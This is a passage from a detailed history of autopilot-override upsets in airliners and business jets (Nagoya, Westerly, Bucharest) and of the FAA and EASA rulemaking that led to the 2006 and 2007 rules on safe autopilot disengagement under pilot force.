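Accounts of the Japanese investigation disagree about which cause it emphasized. Aviation Week's *Japan Wants FAA To Improve MD-11 Autopilot System* reported that investigators cited the autopilot's insufficient capability and function as a major cause. ALPA Japan's *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) says the inquiry blamed the captain, first for disrupting the autopilot by pulling and then for prolonging the oscillations by pushing and pulling. The union rejects that conclusion. Prosecutors charged the captain with professional negligence causing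 death and injury, relying only on the official report, according to ALPA Japan's *日本航空 706 便（MD-11 型機）事故*. The Nagoya District Court acquitted him because he could not have foreseen the accident. The witness quoted above had learned from Douglas that an override would disconnect the autopilot, but he learned the monitor's trip conditions only after the accident and thought other MD-11 pilots had not known them either.

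### The manufacturer's warning and the NTSB's six recommendations

McDonnell Douglas had warned pilots about this hazard in the crew operating manual's section on severe turbulence and heavy rain, where few would look before an ordinary descent. The section told pilots not to overpower the autopilot, since it might disengage with "too much control input" already applied. After the Westerly upset, NTSB staff asked the manufacturer, by then part of Boeing, whether the warning should apply to all flight conditions in which pilots use the autopilot. Following those discussions, Boeing added a general warning on 2 December 1997, nearly 17 months after Westerly. Flight 706 had occurred in the meantime. The new warning told pilots never to apply force to the wheel or column with the autopilot engaged, and to use a disconnect switch immediately if they were dissatisfied with the autopilot or unsure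 about it.

The Board approved of the wording but doubted that it would reach every pilot, because many airlines write their own manuals and don't have to copy the manufacturer's. It wanted the warning in the airplane flight manual, which the FAA approves and which comes with every airplane. The Board had the same concern about a note on the thumbwheel delay that Boeing had published in June 1997, ten days after the Japan Airlines upset.

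In its letter of 25 May 1999, the NTSB made six recommendations to the FAA:

- A-99-39: require Boeing and the airlines to put a warning about forcing the controls against an engaged autopilot in their MD-11 flight manuals.
- A-99-40: direct FAA inspectors to make sure that MD-11 pilots practice disconnecting the autopilot and then flying by hand in a simulator.
- A-99-41: require a modification of the MD-11 autopilot to prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs.
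- A-99-42: review the autopilots of all transport category airplanes and require changes to any that could cause such upsets.
- A-99-43: require all new transport category autopilots to prevent them by design.
- A-99-44: require a warning in the MD-11 manuals about using the thumbwheel during a level-off.

The training recommendation reflected a second feature of the MD-11. In cruise, its control column can be much lighter to move than those of other airplanes, and considerably lighter than at lower speeds and altitudes. A pilot used to heavier controls may therefore pull too far just after the autopilot disconnects. The Board cited its report on a China Eastern MD-11 that was upset near Alaska in 1993 after its slats (panels on the front of the wing) came out in flight.

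In 1994 the Board had asked for the A300 and A310 autopilots to disconnect under a specified input. In 1999 it stated only the result it wanted and let designers choose the mechanism. It noted that some autopilots disconnect whenever a pilot applies force, and claimed that a similar feature would have prevented both MD-11 upsets. That depends on how much force is needed, which the Board did not say. On flight 706, the captain's force did disconnect the autopilot, but only after his pull had reached 50 pounds. With the A300-600's threshold, it would have disconnected at 33 pounds, which might have reduced the upset without preventing it.

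### The Falcon 900 near Bucharest

The Falcon 900B is a three-engine business jet built by Dassault Aviation. On 14 September 1999, Olympic Airways was flying one from Athens to Bucharest for the Greek government, with 13 people on board. The crew was cleared to descend to 15,000 feet. As the airplane neared that altitude at 332 knots, the captain was telling the flight attendant how long remained until landing, and the controller cleared the crew to continue to 5,000 feet.

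The cockpit voice recorder had probably failed long before the accident, so investigators had no record of what the pilots said. The flight data recorder stored the column's position only once a second. Just before the autopilot disconnected, it showed the airplane pitching up at 2.5 g with the column forward, which made no sense. But the autopilot's two computers had saved the last second of data before each automatic disconnection, at 20 samples per second, for maintenance staff. Those data, with simulations by Dassault, explained the contradiction by revealing quick pulls and pushes that the flight recorder had missed.

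The Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000) gives the most probable sequence of events. The crew selected 5,000 feet while the autopilot was starting to level off at 15,000. This made the autopilot revert to holding the airplane's current pitch, about 2.3 degrees nose-down, so the descent continued. The captain noticed that the airplane was not leveling off and pulled gently on the column, probably to help the autopilot. The autopilot treated the pull as a disturbance and moved the stabilizer nose-down to counter it. The captain felt the column getting heavier and pulled harder.

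After three or four seconds, the captain's pull was turning the autopilot's elevator motor at more than 1,000 degrees per second, against a limit of 333. The first autopilot computer disengaged, most probably because a monitor detected the excess speed. The cause is not certain because the trip left no record, but laboratory tests had shown that such a trip often leaves none. Control passed automatically to the second computer, and for about a fifth of a second nothing opposed the captain's pull. The force on the column fell by about 10 dekanewtons (22 pounds), and the column came back sharply. The captain then pushed forward just as the second computer was engaging and commanding nose-up. The second computer disengaged about half a second after the first.

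The stabilizer had moved less than half a degree, compared with 7 degrees at Nagoya. The Inspectorate still criticized an autopilot design that could trim against the pilot, but attributed the start of the oscillations to the sudden change in column force when the first computer disengaged.

During the next 24 seconds, the Falcon pitched up and down ten times. The loads ranged from 4.7 g to minus 3.26 g, well outside the airplane's limits of 2.6 g and minus 1 g. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot tries to stop each swing, but his reaction and the airplane's response both take time, so his correction takes effect when the airplane is already swinging back and makes the next swing larger. The crew reduced thrust and regained control as the speed fell below about 240 knots.

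Seven passengers died, one of them three days later. None of the seven had fastened a seat belt. Olympic's procedure was to switch on the seat-belt sign five minutes before landing, but Dassault's flight manual called for it from the start of the descent. The airplane suffered little structural damage apart from a crack in the top of the fuselage, where a metal catering container had gone through the skin.

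### How much the autopilot contributed

The Inspectorate listed four causal factors: inadequate assessment of the risk from faults in the "pitch feel" system, the crew's override of the autopilot, inappropriate column inputs at high speed after that system had failed, and unfastened seat belts.

On the Falcon, hydraulic actuators move the control surfaces, so the pilot doesn't feel the air pressing on the elevator. Springs provide artificial resistance, and a device called the Arthur unit stiffens them as the stabilizer moves toward its high-speed settings. During the climb, the unit failed in its soft, low-speed position and a "PITCH FEEL" light came on. The captain disconnected the autopilot for ten seconds to check the column, judged the forces normal and reconnected it. Maintenance records listed eight earlier faults linked to the light since 1995. According to the crew, ground engineers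 had told them it should not be a problem.

The failure of the Arthur unit made the upset much worse. In the first oscillation, a pull of about 12 dekanewtons (27 pounds) moved the elevator to 14 degrees nose-up. The Inspectorate calculated that the same force would have moved it to only 4 degrees with the unit working. British and Canadian versions of the flight manual limited the airplane to 260 knots after such a failure. The version that applied to the Greek airplane had no such limit until a French directive of 17 November 1999 introduced it.

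In a leaked report that Learmount described, Greek investigators who ran a parallel inquiry named the feel system's malfunction as the primary cause and criticized the pilots for ignoring the light, which they took for a false warning. A criminal case followed, and the trial was still under way in the spring of 2008 (Bosnakoudis, 2008, *Greek Falcon trial raises thorny issues*).

An incident in Michigan 25 days after the accident is evidence that the feel system was not the whole explanation. The copilot of another Falcon 900B, operated by the Amway Corporation, pulled on the column to begin leveling off at 11,000 feet without disconnecting the autopilot. The autopilot disengaged and the airplane oscillated, with loads from 3.3 g to minus 1.2 g, which also exceeded the type's limits. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, an inspection found no pre-existing anomalies in the airplane. Presumably,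 then, the springs were working properly and an override at high speed was enough alone to start the oscillations.

Neither the flight manual nor the autopilot's pilot manual explicitly warned against overriding the autopilot. On 18 October 1999, Dassault reminded operators not to override it, and the French authority issued a similar bulletin three days later. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Dassault Falcon 900B N523AC, Saturday 9 October 1999* records that the NTSB attributed the Michigan upset to the copilot's "improper use of the autopilot system". This was harsher than its finding on flight 107, where it named both the captain's decisions and insufficient information from the manufacturer as causes.

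The Greek captain had another reason to expect that he could help the autopilot by pulling. He had 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737-400 and 270 on the Falcon, and had flown the 737 three days earlier. On the 737-400, pressure on the column above a threshold switches the autopilot to control wheel steering, a mode in which it stays engaged and follows the pilot's pressure. To do something similar on the Falcon, a pilot had to hold down a button on the wheel, and pulling without the button overpowered the autopilot. The Inspectorate offered the 737 habit and a moment's distraction as possible explanations. The Nagoya investigators had suspected that the captain in that crash was also relying on what he had learned on a Boeing.

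### The same pull before and after disconnection

The harder a pilot pulls against an engaged autopilot, even if only to take over, the further the elevator moves when the autopilot disconnects. While the autopilot is engaged, the pilot's force balances both the feel springs and the autopilot's resistance. After it disconnects, the springs alone balance the whole force, so the elevator moves further. The extra movement is roughly the autopilot's resistance divided by the stiffness of the springs. For the Falcon, the Inspectorate's figures suggest that losing 10 dekanewtons of resistance would move the elevator roughly 12 degrees further with the soft springs and 3 degrees further with the springs working normally. This estimate assumes that the springs respond in proportion to force.

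Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so one degree of elevator deflection produces about six times as much force at flight 107's 354 knots as at an approach speed of 140 knots. The crews had enough altitude to recover, but people in the cabin were harmed.

Using the disconnect button does not remove the problem, since the captain of flight 107 did use it. The disconnection is smooth only if the pilot presses the button before pulling or eases off before pressing it. A pilot who is pulling because the airplane is about to descend through its assigned altitude has little reason to ease off. Designers can set a lower force threshold so that less force builds up before the autopilot disconnects, but accidental disconnections then become more common. They could also make the autopilot's resistance fade over a second or two, but it would then keep opposing a pilot who might be trying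 to avoid another airplane. The 737-400's control wheel steering avoids the jump because the autopilot never disconnects, but the Greek captain may have carried a habit he learned from it to an airplane that worked differently.

The Inspectorate recommended that the FAA and the JAA work toward rules requiring "safe and transient free disengagement" of automatic flight systems. A transient is a disturbance that the pilot has not commanded. Neither the Inspectorate nor the NTSB specified how large a jolt would be acceptable or how hard a pilot should have to pull before the autopilot disconnects.

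## How the American and European rules were written, 1996–2007

When the Romanian inspectors recommended rules on smooth disengagement in 2000, American and European officials had already been working on such rules for about three years. Their work grew out of a study of cockpit automation that the FAA started in 1994, mainly because of Nagoya. The work led to a new American rule in 2006 and a European counterpart in 2007. People disagreed about how large a jolt to allow and whether regulators could plan for overrides without seeming to approve of them, but no one is recorded as disputing that an autopilot should be safe to override.

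### The Human Factors Team

The FAA gave the study to a Human Factors Team drawn from its own staff, NASA and the JAA, with technical advisers from Ohio State University and the universities of Illinois and Texas. According to the FAA's 1999 policy notice *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation*, the team was to look beyond the label of "flightcrew error" to design, training, operations and regulation. It issued its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, on 18 June 1996, a month before the Japanese report on Nagoya and 25 days before the MD-11 upset near Westerly.

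Part of the team's evidence came from flight crews. According to the FAA's 2004 summary of the report, the team often heard about automation "surprises", and crews commonly asked why the airplane had done something or what it would do next. For every aircraft type in the study, people expressed concern about keeping track of the automation's modes. Such testimony can show that a difficulty is widespread, but not how often it leads to an accident. The team also reported that investigators had cited crew error as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents, but that figure doesn't isolate automation.

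The team found that pilots and autopilots could interact in ways that put the airplane hazardously out of trim, as had happened at Nagoya. It also found that autopilots could produce hazardous speeds or try maneuvers that a pilot would not expect, and that flight manuals gave crews too little information about what their autopilots could do. The team saw weaknesses in the whole aviation system behind these problems. Organizations did not pass on what they learned from airplanes in service, which is also a fair description of what happened with Airbus's "Recommended" bulletin. Designers and regulators lacked good methods for judging how people would perform with a new system. The team remarked that it was fairly easy to get agreement that automation should be "human-centered" but much harder to agree on how to achieve it.

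The FAA could not fix all of these problems with one rule, so it chose six issues for the autopilot rulemaking. One was hazardous transients when an autopilot disengages, including those that follow an override.

While experts drafted the rule, the FAA published a stopgap policy notice on 9 September 1999, five days before the Falcon 900 accident near Bucharest. The agency admitted that it had always certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload, on the assumption that the crew would notice when something went wrong. Recent accidents had shown that it could not rely on that assumption. The FAA told certification offices to look for, among other things, autopilots that a pilot could disengage without facing unacceptable out-of-trim forces, though the offices could depart from the notice where they thought it inappropriate. It also cautioned that automatic disengagement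 "may not be the safest autopilot response for all cases", particularly when the airplane was out of trim.

### The working group

The rule itself came from outside the FAA. In 1992 the agency had asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which had 74 member organizations from across the aviation community, to help bring American and European standards into line. In August 1997 the FAA gave the committee a new task, and the committee set up the Flight Guidance System Harmonization Working Group to do it. The group had to update and harmonize the autopilot rules and their guidance, including an earlier JAA proposal for amending them, and review recommendations on crew error and cockpit automation from the NTSB, the Human Factors Team and a similar JAA group. The FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* contains both the assignment and the group's report.

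The FAA allowed 18 months, but the committee took four years and eight months, delivering the result in April 2002. Part of the delay probably came from the size of the job. The group decided that the existing rule was too narrow and wrote a single rule covering autopilots, automatic thrust and flight directors (displays that show a pilot how to steer). It also drafted the long advisory circular that went with the rule.

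To show the new rule's purpose, the group listed eleven accidents and incidents between 1985 and 1999 that the rule might have prevented or made less severe. Pilots had overridden an engaged autopilot in six of them: Moscow, Nagoya, Westerly, the Japan Airlines MD-11 and the two Falcon 900 upsets. The group called the list a very subjective assessment and would not claim that the rule would definitely have prevented any of the events. The list shows that overrides were central to the project, although the group's draft gave them only one short paragraph.

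The organizations with the most to lose from the rule did not oppose that paragraph. When the group met in Phoenix in January 2002 to settle the rule's text, three other issues could have led industry to dissent formally. A change to the advisory material resolved one. The other two were flight tests in icing and whether owners of older airplanes would have to add sensors for speed protection. The FAA and JAA settled both by offering to explain the rule's intent in the preamble, the introduction that the FAA publishes with a rule.

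Airbus filed the only minority opinion, objecting to the use of the same warning whether the autopilot had failed or a pilot had deliberately switched it off. Pilots switch it off on nearly every flight, often during automated height callouts or while a controller is clearing them to land. Airbus feared that they would learn to double-click the button by reflex to silence the warning, and would do the same when the autopilot had failed. It suggested a milder alert for deliberate disengagement. The FAA kept the full warning because someone has to take over the airplane whatever the reason for the disengagement. Airbus's worry was reasonable, but the warning matters most when a crew overrides the autopilot, since neither pilot may have meant to disconnect it.

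### Options the regulators rejected

The group and the FAA considered several narrower and broader versions of the rule. The simplest was to adopt the stricter requirement wherever the American and European rules differed. This would have harmonized the two sets of rules quickly, but neither set dealt with overrides, and both were based on the assumption that crews noticed more than they did.

A much broader rule would have covered the flight management system, the computer crews use to plan and store a route, and every other automatic control function. Its supporters argued that it would make the systems work together consistently, but it went beyond the group's assignment and would have been too expensive for smaller airplanes. The group asked the FAA and JAA to address confusion over flight management systems separately.

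Regulators also rejected a requirement for full envelope protection, which would have kept the airplane within limits of speed, pitch, bank and load, or at least warned the crew when it exceeded them. They judged that most of the accidents involved speed, so protecting speed alone gave better value. The group added that it made little sense to require such limits with the autopilot on but not when a pilot was flying by hand. A fourth proposal would have made automatic thrust switch itself on when the airplane became too slow. Many airplanes have no automatic thrust, and on some of the others a switch deliberately prevents it from engaging by itself, for example on the ground.

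In 1994 the NTSB had urged that the A300 and A310 autopilots always disconnect when a pilot applies a specified force. The list of rejected options does not include this one. The group instead described the result it wanted and left the method to designers, as the NTSB had done by 1999.

### From "unsafe condition" to "potential hazard"

The group had written that the autopilot must not create an "unsafe condition" when the crew forces the controls. Before publishing the text, the FAA changed the phrase to "potential hazard" because it already used "unsafe condition" for the finding that triggers an airworthiness directive. The group's wording would also have been redundant, since another regulation already bars the FAA from certifying an airplane with an unsafe feature.

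The new term, "potential hazard", also describes the danger better. The FAA used it to mean a state that would become dangerous if one more thing happened, such as the pilot letting go. An airplane badly out of trim may fly almost normally as long as a pilot keeps pushing on the controls, so an engineer could argue that nothing unsafe has happened yet. The FAA refused to list all potential hazards because it could not foresee every future design.

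The JAA, meanwhile, proposed the group's recommendation without change. The two versions therefore differed in several places:

| Subject | Working group's text, proposed by the JAA | FAA rule of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement in normal conditions | No significant transient, and the pilot must not need significant force to hold the path | No more than a minor transient |
| Disengagement in other conditions | Recovery must not take exceptional skill or strength | No more than a significant transient, which the rule defines |
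| Pilot forces the controls | No "unsafe condition" | No "potential hazard" |
| Loads on the airplane | No "unacceptable" loads, as a planned rule on structures would define them | No "hazardous" loads |
| Definitions of transients | In the advisory material | In the rule |

When Boeing listed the differences between the two rules in its comments on the American proposal, the FAA replied that they had the same effect even though some terms differed. Under the procedure the FAA and JAA had agreed on for such projects, harmonizing two rules meant that a manufacturer could satisfy both with one certification, even if the wording was not identical.

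This is convincing for most of the table. The planned rule on structures, for instance, was on hold at the FAA, so the agency could hardly refer to it. The first row is less clear. An autopilot that disconnects when the airplane is out of trim leaves the pilot holding a heavy control column, and the group's text directly prohibited that. The FAA's version depends on its definition of a minor transient, under which the crew's actions must be "well within their capabilities". A certification engineer could reach the same answer under either text, but the American one would require more interpretation.

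The JAA never finished its version of the rule. Its successor, EASA, took up the proposal as NPA 18-2006 (a notice of proposed amendment, the European equivalent of the FAA's 2004 notice) and adopted the new CS 25.1329 in 2007. Because the JAA had no counterpart to the FAA's guide to flight testing, the group had planned to put the test procedures in a second European advisory circular.

### Calling an override a "normal event"

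The sharpest disagreement was over the FAA's explanation of the rule, which in a draft notice described an automatic disconnection caused by a pilot's override as a normal condition. The agency asked members of the working group for comments when they met FAA and JAA officials in Toulouse in February 2004. One member strongly objected, fearing that the FAA and manufacturers would take the statement to mean that overriding an autopilot was a normal way to disengage it.

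Whether an override counted as "normal" decided which limit on transients applied. When an autopilot disengages in normal conditions, the FAA's rule allows only a minor transient. A minor transient may slightly increase the crew's workload or cause some physical discomfort in the cabin, but it may not significantly reduce safety margins. In severe weather or after a failure, the rule allows a significant transient, which may greatly reduce safety margins and cause nonfatal injuries. The crew must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If regulators had classed an override as non-normal, a manufacturer could have certified an airplane on which people in the cabin might be injured when a pilot pulled against the autopilot.

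The Westerly upset happened in clear, smooth weather, no failure set it off, and a passenger broke an ankle. The MD-11's behavior would clearly have failed the limit for minor transients. Under the looser limit, the manufacturer could at least have argued that a broken ankle was a non-fatal injury and that the crew had recovered without unusual skill.

Classing an override as normal also kept manufacturers from arguing that it seldom happens. The FAA based its two grades of transient, minor and significant, on the "minor" and "major" failure conditions in its guidance on failures. Engineers may accept worse effects from a failure if it is rare enough, but the FAA ruled out that reasoning for transients. At the Toulouse meeting, a member argued that "rare normal", the rule's term for conditions such as severe weather, was meant to refer to probability. The agency answered that some crews meet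 severe icing every day, and that the system must cope whenever they do.

The FAA partly accepted the objection to its wording. It changed "normal condition" to "normal event", explaining that an override is something a pilot does, whereas a "condition" is a matter of weather or equipment. It added that an override is not the normal or preferred way to disengage an autopilot. It kept the same limit on transients.

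After the FAA published the proposal on 13 August 2004, Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Falcon 900, renewed the objection. According to the FAA's summary, Dassault said that airplanes certified under the existing standards had an excellent safety record. It supported reasonable and feasible protection against overrides, which recent technology had made possible. But it stressed that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the system properly, which required knowing the airplane's systems and using the right procedures.

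The FAA did not change the text. It replied that pilots do not always follow their training, and that overrides had set off several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years. Whatever the pilot's reason for overriding, the agency wrote, the results "must be safe and must not put the crew or passengers in jeopardy".

The FAA disagreed with what it called Dassault's implication that a pilot will always disconnect the autopilot first. That was a stronger claim than the one in the FAA's own summary. In that summary, Dassault said that pilots should know their systems and use them correctly, and it supported protection for when they did not. The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. The FAA did not deny that training mattered, and the working group had recommended that crews learn how both the autopilot and the airplane respond to an override.

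Dassault's argument is weakest where it relies on what pilots know, because a pilot can't be responsible for knowing what the manufacturer has not told him. The Falcon 900's manuals had not explicitly warned against overriding the autopilot, and the MD-11's had not mentioned the thumbwheel delay.

The fear that overriding the autopilot would become an accepted technique deserves more weight than the FAA gave it. The Greek captain at Bucharest may have brought the habit of overriding from the Boeing 737-400. If every new type tolerates an override, more pilots may pick up the habit and take it to an older airplane that doesn't. The new rule would leave thousands of older airplanes unchanged, so the two kinds would fly side by side for decades. But pilots would learn the habit from how the airplanes behaved, and few would read the preamble in which the FAA used the word "normal". Dassault did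 not oppose making the airplanes behave more safely.

### Ten comments and a cost test

Ten parties commented on the proposal, and the FAA made one wording change, in the paragraph on speed protection. It rejected other requests, including one from Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, to remove the reference to injuries and let certification specialists decide which transients were acceptable. The FAA wanted a standard that depended less on the judgment of individual specialists. It published the final rule as Amendment 25-119 on 11 April 2006, and it took effect on 11 May, 12 years after the Nagoya crash.

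Before adopting a rule, the FAA has to find that its benefits justify its costs. The accidents that led to this rule had mostly involved large airliners, but the agency found that new airliners already met the main requirements or would need only minor changes. No American company was building regional jets or turboprops under part 25. Nearly all of the measurable cost would therefore fall on makers of business jets, and the only benefits the FAA could count were accidents averted in business jets.

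The agency expected four new types and estimated the added costs at $530,000 per type for design and testing and $52,000 per airplane built. The total of $116.5 million implies about 2,200 airplanes over ten years. Most of the money would go to speed protection. Protecting against overrides would cost $200,000 per type and $12,000 per airplane for a sensor that measures force on the control column, or about $27 million in all. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association had given the working group the same per-type and per-airplane figures, and the group received no other estimates for the sensor.

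The FAA valued the benefit of averting an accident at $40 million, made up of ten deaths at $3 million each and a $10 million airplane. It discounted future sums, as agencies do, because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere. Averting an accident 18 years from now is worth about $12 million today at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, and about $23 million at 3 percent. The 2004 proposal used 3 percent and had to avert four accidents over 34 years to break even. The final rule used 7 percent as its main case and had to avert seven.

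To judge whether seven was plausible, the FAA used the four relevant events it had found in business jets over 20 years. The same rate over 34 years gives 6.8. The rule therefore breaks even only if events continue at that rate, each would otherwise be a catastrophe, and the rule prevents all of them. The FAA described the four events as incidents but said they could just as easily have been accidents, and it expected more of them as autopilots in business jets became more complex. In 2004 it had said that the expected number was nearly twice the number needed, but the higher discount rate eliminated that margin.

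The FAA weakened its case by saying that no "directly-aligned" autopilot accident had involved a business jet in the 20 years it examined. The working group's list includes the 1999 Falcon 900 accident, which killed seven people after a pilot overrode the autopilot. The FAA may have left it out because the airplane was French and flew for a Greek operator. Including it would have given the FAA an actual case to support its assumption that an override in a business jet can be catastrophic.

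The override requirement alone is easier to defend because it accounts for less than a quarter of the cost. By the FAA's method, it would pay for itself if it prevented about two accidents in 34 years.

### New designs and significant changes

The rule applies to new aircraft types and to significant changes in existing ones. A simple autopilot replacement is usually exempt, but it may have to comply if it is part of a larger cockpit modernization, since the whole project may then be a significant change. The FAA decides separately for each requirement whether compliance is impractical, so an owner might have to meet the override paragraph but not the one on speed protection.

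The FAA defended this flexibility by arguing that if replacing an old autopilot also meant adding expensive sensors, the owner might keep the old one and lose the other safety improvements of the new one. The agency left modified airplanes out of its cost test. It assumed that applicants would apply the new rule only where doing so was worth the cost, and that these projects therefore could not change the result.

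The rule did not by itself change the airplanes in the accidents, though the A300-600 and the A310 had their own directives. The working group considered the NTSB's 1999 request for a review of autopilots in service, but acknowledged that its rule would not affect airplanes already certified.

### Which accidents the FAA cited

The preamble to the 2006 rule links three NTSB recommendations to three accidents, and two of the pairings are almost certainly wrong. It also says that the FAA formed the Human Factors Team partly in response to these recommendations, but two of them date from 1998 and 1999, after the team finished its report in June 1996.

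The first pairing links A-92-035 to Nagoya. NTSB recommendation numbers begin with the year of issue, so this one is about two years older than the accident. In it, the NTSB asked for guidance on autopilot failures that tilt an airplane too slowly for the crew to notice. The FAA had described the incident behind this concern in nearly the same words in its 1999 policy notice. In 1991, an airplane cruising at 31,000 feet rolled gradually into a steep bank after an autopilot failure, lost about 10,000 feet and came close to the speed of sound. The notice doesn't name the airplane, but it was probably the Evergreen International Airlines Boeing 747 whose December 1991 incident near Thunder Bay, Ontario, the working group listed.

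The preamble attributes recommendation A-98-098 to an accident on 12 November 1995, when an American Airlines MD-80 descended too low on approach, clipped some trees and landed short of the runway. But the recommendation was for an audible warning when an airplane banks or pitches beyond the limits of what its autopilot can command, which has little to do with descending too low. It fits much better with the January 1997 accident near Monroe, Michigan, when a Comair Embraer 120 lost control in icing and crashed. The working group's list includes the Comair accident but not the MD-80 accident.

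The final rule pairs each of three recommendations with an accident, but only the third pairing, between A-99-043 and the MD-11 upset near Westerly, is right. The 2004 proposal described Nagoya, the MD-80 and the MD-11 in that order, and separately listed the recommendations in numerical order, without linking any of them to an accident. Somebody preparing the final rule seems to have matched the two lists item by item.

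These errors obscure what the NTSB had asked for after Nagoya, but they don't affect the case for the override paragraph, which rests on accidents whose causes investigators had established. The Board's three recommendations of August 1994 appear in neither the proposal nor the final rule, perhaps because they concerned airplanes already in service. The FAA did not explain in either document why it did not require every new airliner to have the force disconnection that the Board had wanted on the A300 and A310. The closest it came was a caution in its 1999 notice that disconnecting an autopilot may be the wrong response when the airplane is already out of trim.

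## What the rule requires when a pilot forces the controls

The American rule, section 25.1329, took effect in May 2006 and is still in force. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, up to date to June 2026, lists no later amendment. Paragraph (l) prohibits a design in which a pilot's pushing or pulling on the controls against an engaged autopilot would "create a potential hazard".

Paragraph (l) requires an outcome and leaves the method to the manufacturer. It does not require the autopilot to disconnect, which the NTSB had wanted for the A300 and A310, and it specifies no force, height or mode. A manufacturer may build an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot pushes on the controls or one that stays engaged, as long as the push does not leave the airplane in a state where one more event would endanger it.

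The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), the amended edition of advisory circular 25.1329-1C, gives guidance on how to comply. In it, "must" and "may not" restate the rule, while "should" introduces a method that the agency suggests. The FAA writes that an autopilot "should disengage" under a significant force, so disconnection is one accepted design and a manufacturer may propose another.

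### The disconnect button and the warning

Paragraph (a) requires a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on each control wheel, and one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. Each pilot must be able to reach them while using the wheel and the levers. The FAA advises that a pilot should be able to find the autopilot button by touch and press it without changing grip or moving the wheel. It also asks designers to consider whether a pilot holding the wheel far off center or against a heavy force, as in an override, can still reach the button, and whether he might need his other hand.

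Under paragraph (b), the manufacturer must assess what happens if the pilot commands the autopilot to disconnect and it does not. The assessment follows section 25.1309, the general rule on failures, which requires failures with worse effects to be less probable. If the assessment shows that a second way to disconnect is needed, the FAA accepts an "off" position on the engagement switch, a disconnect bar on the panel used to select modes, or the trim switch on the wheel, but not pulling a circuit breaker. The second method should not depend on the disconnect button, and designers should consider whether it could fail unnoticed before it is needed.

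The manufacturer may instead conclude that the pilots could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, but it should demonstrate this in a flight test. In such a landing, the crew would have to override the autopilot all the way to the runway.

In this guidance, the FAA accepts the trim switch as a way to disconnect the autopilot, provided that the disconnection causes no more than a minor jolt. It also allows designers to disable the switch while the autopilot is engaged, since a disabled switch can't cause a jolt. A new airliner could have a switch that is disabled in this way, like the A300-600's, and still follow the guidance, as long as it met paragraph (l) by some other means. Pilots who change airplane types therefore still have to learn which kind of switch the new one has.

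After the autopilot disconnects, paragraph (j) requires a warning that each pilot can both see and hear, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The warning must also be "timely", a word the FAA chose in 2004 instead of a fixed number of seconds so that the period could suit the situation. The sound should continue until a pilot presses the disconnect button, re-engages the autopilot or silences it in some other acceptable way. The loss of automatic thrust requires only a caution. Under EASA's current alerting standard, a warning calls for an immediate response, while a caution calls for immediate awareness and a later response.

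Paragraph (j) applies only after disengagement, so it does nothing for a pilot whose push has left the autopilot engaged.

### How large a jolt the rule allows

Any disconnection must also be smooth, whether the pilot presses the button, forces the column or does nothing. Paragraph (d) allows no more than a minor transient in normal conditions, and paragraph (e) allows up to a significant one in "rare normal" and "non-normal" conditions. A minor transient may cause discomfort in the cabin, and a significant one may cause nonfatal injuries.

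The FAA gave examples of the three conditions. Light and moderate turbulence and most icing are normal. Severe turbulence, wind shear and uneven ice buildup are rare normal. Non-normal conditions are failures, such as a dead engine or a large fuel imbalance between the wings. Since the FAA treats an override as a normal event, disconnecting the autopilot by force in ordinary weather has to meet the stricter limit.

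Paragraph (c) applies the same limit to engaging an autopilot or switching from one to another. This limit would have covered part of the Falcon 900 upset near Bucharest, where control passed from one autopilot computer to the other and nothing opposed the captain's pull for about a fifth of a second. The FAA adds that when several autopilots are engaged together, losing one must also cause no more than a minor transient.

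Paragraph (n) defines a transient as a disturbance in the airplane's control or flight path that is not consistent with the pilots' inputs or the weather. This makes overrides harder to judge than other disconnections, because an override always includes a pilot's input. When the captain of American Airlines flight 107 pulled on the column near Westerly, his pull caused part of the pitch-up. The rest came from the elevator section that the autopilot had been holding and from the sudden loss of resistance. A certification engineer would have to separate out the effect of the pull and grade only the rest.

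The two grades have no numerical definitions. The FAA called them "not absolute" and gave the example of an acceleration that counts as significant in a small commuter airplane but might not in a jumbo jet. The rule does limit the force a pilot may need for recovery, citing section 25.143(c). The circular cites section 25.143(d) for the same limit, as do its paragraphs on other subjects, so the FAA probably renumbered that section after 2006 and left the old reference in the autopilot rule.

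The FAA wrote in 2004 that, in tests, the pilot's hands should be off the controls when the autopilot disconnects, unless a cockpit alert has already told the crew that the airplane is out of trim. The pilot takes up to about a second to recognize the upset, then waits three more seconds in climb, cruise or descent, or one second on approach. These delays are much the same as those in the 1968 circular. They are realistic when an autopilot quits on its own. In an override, they are realistic only if the pilot has just let go, and the pilots at Westerly and Bucharest were still pulling.

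### Autopilots that disconnect under force

The circular covers two kinds of autopilot. One kind disconnects when one pilot, or both together, apply a "significant" force, meaning a force the FAA considers consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot. It should not disconnect when a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat in cruise.

The only figure in the guidance is 25 pounds on the column or wheel, which the FAA has found to be a significant force on some airplane types, except during approaches. To avoid unwanted disconnections, the FAA has accepted higher forces for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds on some aircraft, without naming a maximum. Sidesticks may need different figures. The threshold on the A300-600 was 33 pounds. On Japan Airlines flight 706, the MD-11's monitor disconnected the autopilot at about 50 pounds during a descent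 from cruise, where the FAA's 25-pound figure would have applied.

Raising the threshold near the ground serves the same purpose as the exception Airbus once made below 400 feet. It restricts the pilot less, because a hard enough push still disconnects the autopilot. But the NTSB's objection also applies here, though less strongly. A crew that pushes against the autopilot with 30 pounds of force at 300 feet may exceed the cruise threshold but not the landing one, and is unlikely to know either number.

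The FAA also points out that the force that disconnects an autopilot can differ from the force that moves the elevator. If the elevator starts to move at 15 pounds and the autopilot disconnects at 25, a pilot pushing with a force between the two is flying against an autopilot that is still engaged. If the elevator did not move until 40 pounds, any push strong enough to change the airplane's path would already have disconnected the autopilot. That would protect against mistrimming, but the column would feel locked until the autopilot disconnected, which is roughly how the sudden release near Bucharest came about.

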